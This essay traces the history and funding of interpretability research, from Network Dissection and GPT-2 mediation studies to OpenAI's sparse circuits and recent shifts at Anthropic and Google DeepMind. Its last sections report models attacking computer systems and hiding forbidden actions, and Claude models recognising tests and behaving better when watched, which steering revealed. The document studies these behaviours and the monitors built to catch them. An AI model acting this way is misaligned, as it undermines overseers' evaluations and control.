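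They also had raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, check the labels. The raters saw 15 pictures for each neuron and judged whether a phrase described the highlighted patches. For neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet that people could interpret, the raters accepted 71% of the program's labels, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the program's labels, partly because Broden had too few words for simple patterns.

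The experiment that matters most for circuits research tested whether single neurons are special at all. An earlier study had found no difference in meaning between single neurons and random mixtures of them. If that were right, neurons would be an arbitrary place to start. The MIT group took the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and replaced them with 256 random mixtures. If f(x) is the layer's list of activations for a picture x, and Q is a random rotation, the new list is

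r = Q f(x)

The rest of the network, g, can first undo the rotation, because g(Qᵀr) = g(f(x)), so the altered network gives exactly the same answers as the original. But its units detected 80% fewer different concepts. Training had lined up many concepts with single neurons, although the network could have worked just as well without this. Later that year, *Feature Visualization* reported a similar tendency from looking at pictures, without measuring it as the MIT group had.

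A score also let the group compare whole networks. ResNet, the deepest design, had the most distinct detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The score also showed effects that accuracy alone would not have revealed. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer produced many more detectors, with almost no change in accuracy. Batch normalization, a common technique for speeding up training, slightly raised accuracy but greatly reduced the number of detectors.

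Olah's group didn't have this kind of number and mostly didn't want it. The program can find only what is on its list. Nobody had predicted high-low frequency detectors, so nobody had labelled pictures for them. The program also keeps only the best label for each neuron, which can make a neuron with several meanings look simpler than it is. For example, one neuron in a GoogLeNet trained on photographs of places responded to both white ellipsoids and jets. And the method ignores the weights between neurons, so it could label a wheel detector and a car detector without revealing that one feeds the other.

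### What happens when the neurons are gone

A neuron that responds to trees may have no effect on the network's answer. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, tested this by switching off neurons in a VGG network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer included detectors for 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, although nobody had given the network labels for any of these.

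For each kind of scene, the researchers removed neurons one at a time to see which mattered most. The four most important for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0% without those four, and to 53.5% without the top 20, where guessing would give 50%. The network could still recognize other scenes almost as well as before. When the researchers kept only those 20 neurons and removed the other 492, it still identified ski resorts with 77.7% accuracy. The same pattern held on average across all 365 kinds of scene.

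They also studied networks that generate pictures. Removing 20 tree neurons from a network that drew churches erased more than half of the tree area, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door neurons added a door where one made sense, such as in place of a window, but not in the sky.

The Clarity team similarly removed a neuron for heads facing right. The MIT group removed neurons for every class and reported the results as numbers, which makes it harder to suspect them of picking good examples. But removing a snow detector can show that it matters for recognizing ski resorts without showing how the network detects snow. Olah's group could explain how a network detects curves well enough to write the weights by hand, and neither MIT paper attempts that kind of explanation.

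### Public money, and company money too

*Network Dissection* acknowledges two sources of American public money. Antonio Torralba, the last author, had a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), and Aude Oliva had a Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, a Defense Department award paid for by the Office of Naval Research. A longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), also acknowledges a second NSF grant and an explainable AI program at DARPA, the US military's research agency.

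The shorter paper also thanks Google and Amazon for awards, Nvidia for hardware, a joint research centre with Toyota, and Facebook for Bolei Zhou's fellowship. So the university work also relied partly on the industry that employed Olah, though no single company could have ended it by withdrawing its support.

These lists show that a group could do this research on ordinary academic money and keep it going. In 2020 Bau and Torralba were still at MIT and still working on the same question, though Zhou had moved to the Chinese University of Hong Kong by then. They had kept at it for about as long as Olah's group spent at OpenAI. The lists don't show that a public agency chose to fund the study of neurons, because professors often use one grant for several projects and none of the acknowledgements gives amounts.

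### Looking for mechanisms in language models

Academics were also looking inside language models before Olah's group moved from images to text. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied gender bias in GPT-2, which OpenAI had released. Eight of the nine authors were at Harvard, the Technion in Israel or Tel Aviv University. The ninth, Jesse Vig, did the work at the Palo Alto Research Center, a corporate laboratory, and later joined Salesforce.

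Vig and colleagues borrowed their method from medical statistics. A drug may treat a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches, for which patients take aspirin, and the aspirin may affect the disease too. Statisticians try to separate the drug's direct effect from its effect through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated a neuron like the aspirin, as something that the input affects and that in turn affects the output.

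Their example begins "The nurse said that", and the model has to predict the next word. They measured the bias as

y = probability of "he" / probability of "she"

For "nurse", this ratio was 3.1% / 22.4%, or about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised it to 31.5% / 2.4%, or about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

To measure one neuron's part in this, they left "nurse" in the sentence but set the neuron to the value it would have had for "man". If this raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, say, the neuron's indirect effect would be 0.28 / 0.14 − 1 = 1. To measure the effect that bypasses the neuron, they changed the word but held the neuron at its old value. They found that much of the bias passed through a small part of the network, and that some parts amplified one another's effects.

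This approach finds the neurons that matter for a behaviour without anyone having to know what they detect. Circuits researchers had started with what a neuron detects, and could spend months studying a neuron that had little effect on anything a user would notice. But Vig and colleagues did not use the weights to explain why a neuron responded as it did.

Mor Geva led a study that came closer to that. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) concerns the MLP blocks of a transformer, also called feed-forward layers. Elhage and colleagues left these blocks out of their small models a year later. Geva's paper describes a block like this, leaving out the biases:

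FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the list of numbers that enters the block. Each row of K is a "key", a pattern that the block compares with x. Each row of V is a "value", which the block adds to its output in proportion to how well its key matches x. The function f can replace negative numbers with zero. In that case, if two keys score 3 and −1, the block outputs three times the first value and none of the second.

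A key is the set of weights going into a neuron, and a value is the set of weights coming out, so the arithmetic is the same as for any other neurons. The new idea was to treat each pair as a stored memory and ask which texts activate it and what it then adds to the prediction. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suggests that this is still a useful way to look at them.

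Geva later had a post at Tel Aviv University. Geva and Bau co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Who founded the field?

Given this university work, people disagree about how much Olah's group started. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) credits Olah with the term "mechanistic interpretability", which he first used publicly in the Circuits thread. He has confirmed that he wanted to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which many researchers had begun to distrust. *Mechanistic?* calls the approach "crucial and novel" in work on images.

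They say this kind of research was much less novel in work on language. Language researchers had been publishing detailed studies of what neural networks learn about grammar since at least 2016. They started a workshop, BlackBoxNLP, in 2018, and by 2020 their field's main conference had a track for such research. They had already linked single neurons to sentiment and syntax, often checking the results by intervening in the network. When the circuits group took up language in 2021, other researchers were already asking similar questions.

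The two communities had little contact. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until the middle of 2023 people who called their work mechanistic usually shared it on blogs, forums and chat servers, where many academics never saw it. Popular guides for newcomers often started the field's history in 2021 or 2022. One guide, by Neel Nanda, traced activation patching (copying activations from one run of a model into another) to a 2022 paper, while Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to two papers from 2020, one of them by Vig and colleagues. Yonatan Belinkov, one of Vig's co-authors and a founder of BlackBoxNLP, complained in 2023 that a new paper had ignored about five years of earlier research.

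The word now has several meanings. Strictly, it describes research that finds the causes of a model's output in its internal workings, a description that fits Vig and colleagues' work well. People also use it for any study of a model's insides, for any work by the community around the circuits papers, or for interpretability in general. Anyone who uses it for that community's work will conclude that Olah founded the field, because they have defined the field as the work of people who followed him.

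Amodei is more favourable to Olah, whom he called in 2025 "one of the first to attempt a truly systematic research program" to open up neural networks and understand all their pieces. He conceded that what he had seen at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic influenced his account, and he is also Olah's friend and co-founder. Saphra has a stake too, because she has published in the older community of language researchers whose work she and Wiegreffe think newcomers overlooked.

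These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amodei says "one of the first", and Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that the work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies because it explained how pairs of attention heads work together. But if "systematic" means examining every neuron in a layer, the MIT group was doing that in 2017, and it cited a 2015 paper that had already found object detectors in networks trained on scenes. Olah's more distinctive aim was to explain the connections between neurons as well, until the whole network was accounted for. He has a strong claim to have founded and named that program, but the broader study of what goes on inside neural networks had many founders, and a large share of them worked in universities.

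### What a university would have made harder

Academic careers depend on publications, and circuits research produced few of the usual kind. Olah told 80,000 Hours that clear explanations and interactive graphics seldom helped academics get hired or promoted. He helped found the journal Distill partly so that such work would count as proper papers. By 2021 he had concluded that much of this plan was wrong, because flexible institutions would judge unusual work on its merits wherever it appeared, traditional ones found Distill too strange, and few fell in between. Some people also thought it corrupt that he and his colleagues published in their own journal.

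He had come to think that effort was a bigger obstacle than credit. Even if a university treats a tutorial like any other paper, few people will write one to advance their careers if it takes five times as long. The same must have been true of an article like *Curve Detectors*. *Network Dissection* was a safer project for a student. It was eight pages long plus references, introduced a score and used it to rank well-known networks.

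Software would probably have been a harder problem. University grants usually pay for students more readily than for permanent programmers, and students leave when they graduate. Academics could build research software, and the MIT group did publish its code and data. But maintaining a public website like Microscope is a different job, and it does very little for a student's career.

The most familiar argument for working in a company is that academics don't have the newest models. Olah estimated that outside safety researchers would be one to three years behind, with academic labs closer to three. He guessed that many labs had only a couple of GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, and nobody who knew how to train even a moderately large model. He told 80,000 Hours that the gap was growing "pretty dramatically".

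The argument is fair for large language models but poor for InceptionV1, which was about five years old when *Zoom In* came out. The Clarity team had chosen to be further behind than Olah feared academics would be. Vig and colleagues were only about a year behind when they studied GPT-2, but they could do this because OpenAI had released the model's weights, and it did not release GPT-3's. For models like GPT-3 or CLIP, how far behind outside researchers are depends on what the owner decides to share.

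Olah saw a way around the problem, since interpretability researchers don't need to train their own models. He compared AI with particle physics and astronomy, where no single laboratory can build its own collider or space telescope and scientists have learned to share. He also asked how companies could share powerful models safely, but had no answer.

### The university places Olah could have had

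Olah had a way into academia without a degree. While he was studying machine learning in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer based in Montreal, invited applications from PhD students. Olah spent about a week writing him an email, and Bengio's group accepted him. Olah has not explained why he didn't go.

Later, a university encouraged him to apply for a professorship, which surprised him because he thought of universities as very traditional. He didn't name the university or say when this happened, but it suggests that at least one department valued his research enough to overlook his missing degrees. He advised people choosing between a PhD and a company to compare the particular groups they would join, and thought that a PhD quite often gave people better mentorship.

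A university could probably have supported the InceptionV1 research, though more slowly and with less polished software. The network was public, the computing needs were small, and the MIT group had shown that academics could spend years on individual neurons. The first work on transformers used very small models, so it might have been possible at a university too. The MIT group did not trace circuits through the weights, although it had access to the same networks. This suggests that universities lacked someone who wanted to do it, and in those years that mostly meant Olah.

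As Bengio's student, Olah would have had time to study neurons but no way to hire Schubert or Cammarata, and he might never have worked with Mordvintsev. A professorship would have been closer to what OpenAI gave him, because professors choose their own problems and recruit people to work on them, though they also have to raise the money.

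## Did grants and donors pay for any of it?

Private donors supported Olah before any company did. In 2012, the foundation run by PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel chose him as one of 20 young fellows. Each received $100,000 over two years and advice from people in the technology business, according to the Thiel Foundation's *Peter Thiel Announces 2012 Class of “20 Under 20” Thiel Fellows*. Olah, then 19, planned to use 3D printing to reduce scarcity, Maclean's reported in *Two new Thiel Fellows are Canadian*.

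The Thiel Foundation chose him for a project unrelated to neural networks, but he was free to work on whatever he wanted. He switched to machine learning roughly halfway through, so about $50,000 of Thiel's money paid for his start in the field.

Olah told 80,000 Hours that the endorsement he got with his $100,000 grant was worth more than the money. The adults in his life had not supported his plans, but they "totally came around" after he received the grant.

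In 2012 or 2013, Olah also had dinner with Dario Amodei, then a graduate student, and Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which recommends charities. Amodei had met Karnofsky by giving GiveWell an imprudently large share of his student stipend. Olah explained his hopes for 3D printing, and Karnofsky replied that the work didn't seem valuable but would be a good way to develop skills. Olah was annoyed by this for some years but later grateful. Karnofsky gave him no money and didn't suggest machine learning, but he later ran Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that became one of OpenAI's large donors.

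### Gifts to OpenAI

When Olah joined OpenAI in 2018, it relied almost entirely on donations. Its tax filings, summarized in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, show $49.9 million in contributions that year, or 99.9% of its revenue, and $51.5 million in spending. The contributions included a $20 million gift pledged in 2017. OpenAI (2018) named several new donors in February, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

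In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, paid equally over three years. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board to help oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to do more good than the money, and thought that working closely with OpenAI was more likely to have the impact it wanted than supporting "any particular line of research".

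Nobody can trace any of this grant to interpretability. Open Philanthropy didn't mention the subject when it explained its decision, and Olah joined OpenAI about a year and a half later. However, the grant's three-year term ended in about March 2020, when *Zoom In* came out, so it overlapped with much of the Clarity team's work. The annual payment equals 19% of what OpenAI spent in 2018, so if OpenAI had spread the money evenly over all its work, the grant would have paid for about a fifth of the team's costs that year.

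Open Philanthropy had close personal ties to OpenAI. It disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who later co-founded Anthropic.

The payroll is better evidence that donors paid for circuits research. In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit paid Olah $286,073, and related organizations paid him another $133,485, according to ProPublica. The nonprofit thus provided about 68% of his pay, and it paid him more than it paid anyone else named in that year's filing. Nearly all of the nonprofit's income still came from donations. In 2020 it also paid about half the salary of Jacob Hilton, who led one of the Distill articles on interpretability. The donors had given to OpenAI as a whole, and OpenAI's managers chose to spend some of the money on people who studied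 neurons.

### A charity with a company inside it

By 2019 most of OpenAI's staff worked for a new company, OpenAI LP. OpenAI (2019) announced it that March as a "capped-profit" company, a mixture of a business and a nonprofit. Investors could make money up to a limit agreed in advance, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they invested.

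The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. (In 2025 OpenAI turned the company into a public benefit corporation, as it explains in OpenAI's *Our structure*.)

OpenAI wanted investors because it expected to spend billions of dollars on computing power and staff. It later said that it had realized this in 2017, and that the sum was far more than its leaders thought a nonprofit could raise. The Clarity team was still studying InceptionV1 and was not the reason OpenAI needed the money.

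The first investors included both a venture capital firm, Khosla Ventures, and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder who also donated to the nonprofit and sat on its board. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of this first round but became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its technology that July.

### Anthropic's first investors

Anthropic raised its first money from some of the same people. In May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced a $124 million funding round led by Tallinn. The other investors it named were James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Schmidt had been Google's chief executive. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was also Open Philanthropy's main funder.

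Olah told 80,000 Hours that Tallinn cared a lot about AI safety, and that the others were individuals "rather than VCs" (venture capital firms), though one of them, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, is an organization. These investors may have been more patient than a venture fund, which has to return money to its own backers. Anthropic told them it expected to focus on research for now.

Anthropic's funders were paying partly for interpretability research. The company's announcement lists seven pieces of earlier research by its team, two of which are the circuits work and the study of CLIP's neurons. Anthropic also promised tools to make large models easier to interpret.

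Still, this was an investment, not a grant. Tallinn had given money to OpenAI in 2018 with no prospect of a return, while in 2021 he and the others received a stake in a company that might become valuable. A donor with the same concerns could now support the same kind of research and perhaps make a profit, an opportunity that a university could not offer.

### Grants for circuits research

Before 2021, the grant closest to the group's own work was only $25,000, which Open Philanthropy gave towards the Distill Prize for clear explanations of machine learning. The prize's $125,000 came from Open Philanthropy, DeepMind, Jeff Dean, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and Olah himself. According to the journal Distill, the money was for awards of about $10,000, and the prize was legally separate from the journal. Open Philanthropy thought better explanations might eventually make machine learning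 easier to interpret, but this was "not a major consideration" in its decision.

An opportunity for funding came in October 2021, when Open Philanthropy asked for research proposals on making AI systems do what their designers intend. Interpretability was one of four subjects. Olah, by then at Anthropic, wrote that part of the request, which Bergal and Beckstead published as *Interpretability* (2021).

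He asked for research that turns a network's weights into algorithms people can understand. He preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a model to a looser account of the whole. The methods had to work on standard networks and be able to find unexpected things, which would rule out a method that only checks neurons against a fixed list of concepts. This closely matches the Circuits thread, and the request recommended the thread's articles and free notebooks to applicants.

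Olah also proposed three ways to tell whether someone had fully understood a network:

- They can say what every neuron does, and show that each neuron's weights produce its feature if the features in the previous layer are what they claim.
- They have a theory that explains every weight, such as why a wheel should count towards a car only at the bottom of the picture.
- They can write a working copy of the network by hand without looking at the original weights.

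He thought researchers had roughly met all three standards for the curve circuits, but not for any complete network of interest. InceptionV1 was the closest, with about 30% of its neurons understood. He had given about the same share in his 2020 slides, so it seems nobody had understood much more of the network since. He recommended finding new features and circuits as a fairly safe project for beginners, because a careful person could count on finding something.

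Open Philanthropy's grant terms suited a small academic project. Anyone could apply for up to $1 million over as much as two years, including people in companies or working alone. Open Philanthropy would not renew the grants, though it might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for larger ones. Recipients had to send a three-page report every six months. Proposals were due on 10 January 2022, a few weeks after the first transformer circuits paper came out.

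Open Philanthropy made the awards in April 2022, according to its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, which names 23 recipients. The awards totaled $15.7 million after a later increase. Five recipients, all at universities, were to work on interpretability, including David Bau of *Network Dissection*, who had moved to Northeastern University. Open Philanthropy doesn't list the individual amounts, but equal shares would have given the five about $3.4 million in total.

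### What a small team would have cost

OpenAI never published the Clarity team's budget, but its tax filings allow a rough estimate. In 2018 it had 113 employees, according to Civic Intelligence's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a copy of that year's filing. Total spending per employee was

$51.5 million / 113 ≈ $456,000

This is probably too high for a team that studied one free model, because it includes OpenAI's computing costs for much larger experiments. Pay and benefits alone averaged about $136,000, but that is probably too low, since OpenAI was growing and many of the 113 may have worked there for only part of the year. Olah's own pay and benefits in 2019 came to about $431,000. If each of the team's five members cost $400,000 a year, including an office and some computing, the total would be

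5 × $400,000 = $2 million a year

At that rate, the team would have cost about $4.5 million between Olah's arrival in 2018 and his departure at the end of 2020, or 15% of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI.

Researchers on grants cost much less. According to Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy set aside about $1.3 million in 2021 to support five PhD students for five years, or about $52,000 a year each. It also gave Neel Nanda $70,000 for independent research on interpretability. Five people at the students' rate would cost about $260,000 a year, an eighth or so of the estimate for the Clarity team. But the team's software depended on experienced engineers, who probably wouldn't have left OpenAI for that pay.

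| Item | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Olah's Thiel Fellowship | $50,000 |
| One PhD student on Open Philanthropy's 2021 fellowship | $52,000 |
| Largest standard grant under the 2021 request | $500,000 |
| Five people studying InceptionV1 at OpenAI's rates (estimate) | $2 million |
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | $10 million |
| Anthropic's computing cluster | Tens of millions |

If "tens of millions" means at least $20 million, Anthropic's cluster cost at least ten times as much as the Clarity team. Each year, the largest standard grant under the 2021 request would have paid for at most about nine days of the cluster, nine PhD students, or a quarter of the Clarity team.

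### Which stages could a grant have covered?

A grant covered Olah's first months in machine learning. Grants could also have paid for feature visualization, but at Google Olah had Mordvintsev's help without having to raise money for it.

Open Philanthropy was giving OpenAI five times as much each year as the InceptionV1 circuits team probably cost, but no funder seems to have wanted this particular research. In 2017 Open Philanthropy preferred to back an organization, partly because it thought that labs building advanced AI would be essential places for safety researchers to work. It first asked for circuits research by name six months after the Circuits thread had finished.

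Funders would also have found it hard to choose the project in 2018. The group had no curve circuit to show, few other researchers believed in the approach, and Olah had no degree. He might have won a small grant on his reputation, but $2 million a year for five people would have been a much bigger risk. The 2021 request came after the group had published its best evidence, so applicants could cite examples that Olah didn't have in 2018.

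A grant of $500,000 a year could also have supported a few people doing the first work on small transformers, but it could not have paid for Anthropic's large models. Even a gift as large as Open Philanthropy's to OpenAI would have covered at most half of the cluster.

More money would not have been enough to trace circuits in the newest models owned by companies. Open Philanthropy offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger language models, which customers could use and adjust through an online service. But customers couldn't see the models' neurons or weights, so they could not have used the service to trace a circuit.

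## Has the work outgrown its first employers since 2021?

The core group has scattered, but at least four of its seven members continued with interpretability after 2021. Shan Carter was writing with Olah at Anthropic by 2023, and both co-wrote the company's 2025 paper on tracing circuits in language models, which Gao and colleagues cite. Gabriel Goh was still publishing from OpenAI in 2024. Nick Cammarata started another interpretability project at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, according to his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Schubert, Petrov and Voss are not listed on OpenAI's 2024 or 2025 papers or Anthropic's 2025 paper, and it is unclear what they work on now.

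OpenAI kept studying the subject after Olah left. Cammarata's project, published in 2023, used language models to explain neurons in other language models. By its most generous measure, people could interpret only about 1.7% of those neurons. One of his co-authors, Dan Mossing, later worked on OpenAI's 2025 circuits paper. Leo Gao was first author of both that paper and the 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders, which Goh co-authored. When OpenAI took up circuits again, Mossing and Gao had therefore each worked with a former member of the Clarity team, Mossing with Cammarata and Gao with Goh.

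### Training a model to have few connections

The Clarity team tried to untangle networks that had already been trained. Gao and colleagues instead trained small transformers on Python code in a way that discouraged tangled connections. Each neuron in their networks connects to a few dozen others, compared with thousands in an ordinary network, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

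After every training step, the program keeps the weights furthest from zero in each table and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually keeps fewer. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The program also restricts activations, leaving about one in four nonzero.

A model with so few connections can't easily spread one concept over many neurons, because every extra neuron needs connections of its own. The researchers could also make the model wider without adding connections. A million nonzero weights, for example, would give 10,000 neurons 100 each, or 40,000 neurons 25 each. Widening the models this way made them both more capable and easier to interpret, whereas removing connections from a model of fixed size made it easier to interpret but less capable.

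To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one of them, it must close a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark, depending on which opened it. For each task, another program looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do the job. It gave every neuron, and every other number that one part of the model passes to another, a switch s that is either 1 or 0:

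new value = s · x + (1 − s) · x̄

Here x is the usual activation and x̄ is its average over the training data. Switching a neuron off fixes it at its average, so it no longer carries information about the current text. The program set the switches to keep both the errors and the circuit small. An on–off switch has no slope that training can use, so the program used the slope of a smooth curve instead.

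The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which roughly means giving the right answer a probability of 86% (e^−0.15). At equal loss on the training data, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary, or dense, model.

They also tested each circuit by freezing everything outside it, and the model could still do the task. When they disabled only the circuit, performance fell sharply.

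### Closing quotes and counting brackets

The circuit for closing quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron near the start of the model responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described the same division between where a head attends and what it copies.

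The researchers drew a testable prediction from a model's circuit for closing Python lists. A list inside another list needs two closing brackets at the end. The model detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

Suppose the text is 10 tokens long and the threshold is 0.15. A simple list has one opening bracket, so its average is 1/10 = 0.1 and the model closes one bracket. A list within a list has two, so its average is 2/10 = 0.2 and the model closes both. But if a longer inner list brings the text to 20 tokens, the average falls to 2/20 = 0.1, and the model should wrongly close only one.

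The real model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also produce the opposite error by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a simple list. These results are better evidence than a small circuit alone, because the researchers used the mechanism to predict failures on inputs they had not used to find it.

The researchers explained only three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple. Each took about a day. The bracket circuit was much less isolated than the quotation-mark one, since its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. In harder tasks, many neurons still served several functions.

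A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and concluded that the method can't fully explain the most advanced models. They hope instead to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3.

They also tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, using small translators that convert each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. They call these results preliminary.

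OpenAI released the models, circuits and code, so researchers elsewhere could continue the work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports testing one of these models weight by weight. A substantial share of its nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

### Did OpenAI manage without the founders?

In one sense, OpenAI continued the research without the people who started it. None of the Clarity team wrote the 2025 paper, and its central technique comes more from research on making networks smaller than from the Circuits thread.

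Olah and Anthropic still influenced OpenAI's return to circuits research. Olah's new group at Anthropic had already trained models to be easier to interpret in 2022, by restricting activations instead of weights, and OpenAI's 2025 paper cites that work. The paper also credits Olah with finding the first circuits in image models and bases its account of why neurons are hard to interpret partly on Anthropic's work. The 22 people thanked for discussions include Olah, Goh and Neel Nanda, and at least five of the 22 worked at Anthropic. OpenAI's revival is good evidence that a company could lose Olah and later produce new circuits research, but not that it would have started such research without him.

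Staff have also moved to Anthropic, Olah's company. Jeff Wu, a co-author of OpenAI's 2024 paper, was there by January 2025. Mossing had joined by May 2026, when *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) listed both men among its Anthropic authors. Another author was Evan Hubinger, who in 2019 had explained Olah's views on safety.

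### Google DeepMind and the "hundreds"

Google DeepMind has a team that has continued through a change of leader, which Olah's group did not face before 2021. Nanda joined the team expecting to work as an individual researcher. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the leader stepped down a few months later and he took over "by accident". At the time of the interview, he led about eight people.

Nanda took over an existing team at DeepMind, so Olah did not create that team through his influence on Nanda. But Olah's work on image models had drawn Nanda to the subject, and Olah had hired him as roughly the fourth member of Anthropic's interpretability team. DeepMind was able to replace its team's previous leader partly because Anthropic had trained Nanda.

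Google DeepMind also has interpretability researchers from another tradition. Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, runs a separate team there. She and Lisa Schut took a strategic concept from the chess program AlphaZero and taught it to grandmasters, including former world champions, using positions that AlphaZero could solve but they couldn't. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that this was the only case he knew of in which people had extracted superhuman knowledge from a model. The work comes close to microscope AI, the most speculative of the uses Olah had hoped for in 2019.

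The often repeated figure of "hundreds" of people in the field comes from Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours. He said "hundreds of people" in one episode and "potentially hundreds" in the other, without giving a source, and Nanda did not comment on the number. Nanda put Anthropic's team at 25 or more. Adding his own eight and the six authors of OpenAI's 2025 paper gives

25 + 8 + 6 = 39

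Nanda had also mentored about 50 people, some of whom would be counted twice. The total is still below 100, so Wiblin's figure must include many students and researchers elsewhere. His figure is plausible, especially if the field is defined broadly, but nobody seems to have counted.

The author list of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* shows how widely the work has spread. Here are the employers that Sharkey and colleagues give for its first 25 authors in the January 2025 version:

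| Type of employer | Authors | Share | Share without Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Leap Laboratories) | 6 | 24% | 32% |
| Universities (MIT, Northeastern, Harvard, King's College London with Imperial) | 7 | 28% | 37% |
| Nonprofits and other independent groups | 12 | 48% | 32% |

Six of the 12 authors in the last row came from Apollo Research, where Lee Sharkey worked. Organizations often recruit their own staff for a project like this, so the last column is probably a better guide. In that column, the authors fall into three roughly equal groups.

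Of these 25 people, only Nanda had co-written any of the group's main works to 2021. The field no longer depends on its first employers for people, even if it still depends on companies for access to the models they keep private. However, a survey's authors are not a random sample of the field, and the table doesn't show who has the most computing power or the newest models.

### Two companies change their aim

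Anthropic's interpretability team announced on 3 December 2026 that it had moved away from its original goal of fully understanding neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had shifted substantially over the previous year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. The team also planned to study models at other levels of detail.

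Lindsey gives several reasons. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss what matters. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic wants to know why. Researchers have found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but have had more success translating its internal activity into words. Anthropic now builds monitors on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

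Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one translation method, which uses two copies of the language model being studied. One copy receives a list of activations and writes a description of it. The other tries to reproduce the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for close reproductions, so a description that leaves out important information scores poorly.

This training doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the researchers checked them with other methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The method can suggest what a model is representing, but unlike a circuit, it doesn't show which weights produced that representation.

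Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team said it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would instead choose practical safety problems, test its methods on them, and try the simplest method first.

They took Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a model. In the company's usual tests, the rate of bad behaviour had fallen to zero, but this was partly because Sonnet could tell that it was being tested. Lindsey's team compared the activations h for a prompt about being tested with those for a prompt about talking to a real user:

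v = h(test) − h(real user)

They then subtracted the vector v from the model's activations during the tests, and the model behaved badly in about 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had worked on for years, did no better than this single subtraction.

### Company pressure or honest disappointment?

The companies' needs probably affected both decisions. A company has to decide whether a model is safe before releasing it, and researchers who can help by next month are more useful than researchers who may explain the whole model in 10 years. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that monitoring has to be cheap, because an expensive monitor could double Google's cost of running Gemini. He also found it easier to get a safety method adopted if it solved a problem that other staff already had.

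Working at a company also gives researchers early access to new models and to private records of their training, which draws them to questions about those models. OpenAI let the Clarity team spend years studying an old image classifier that OpenAI had not built, but a company whose models break into other people's computers has more urgent questions for its interpretability team.

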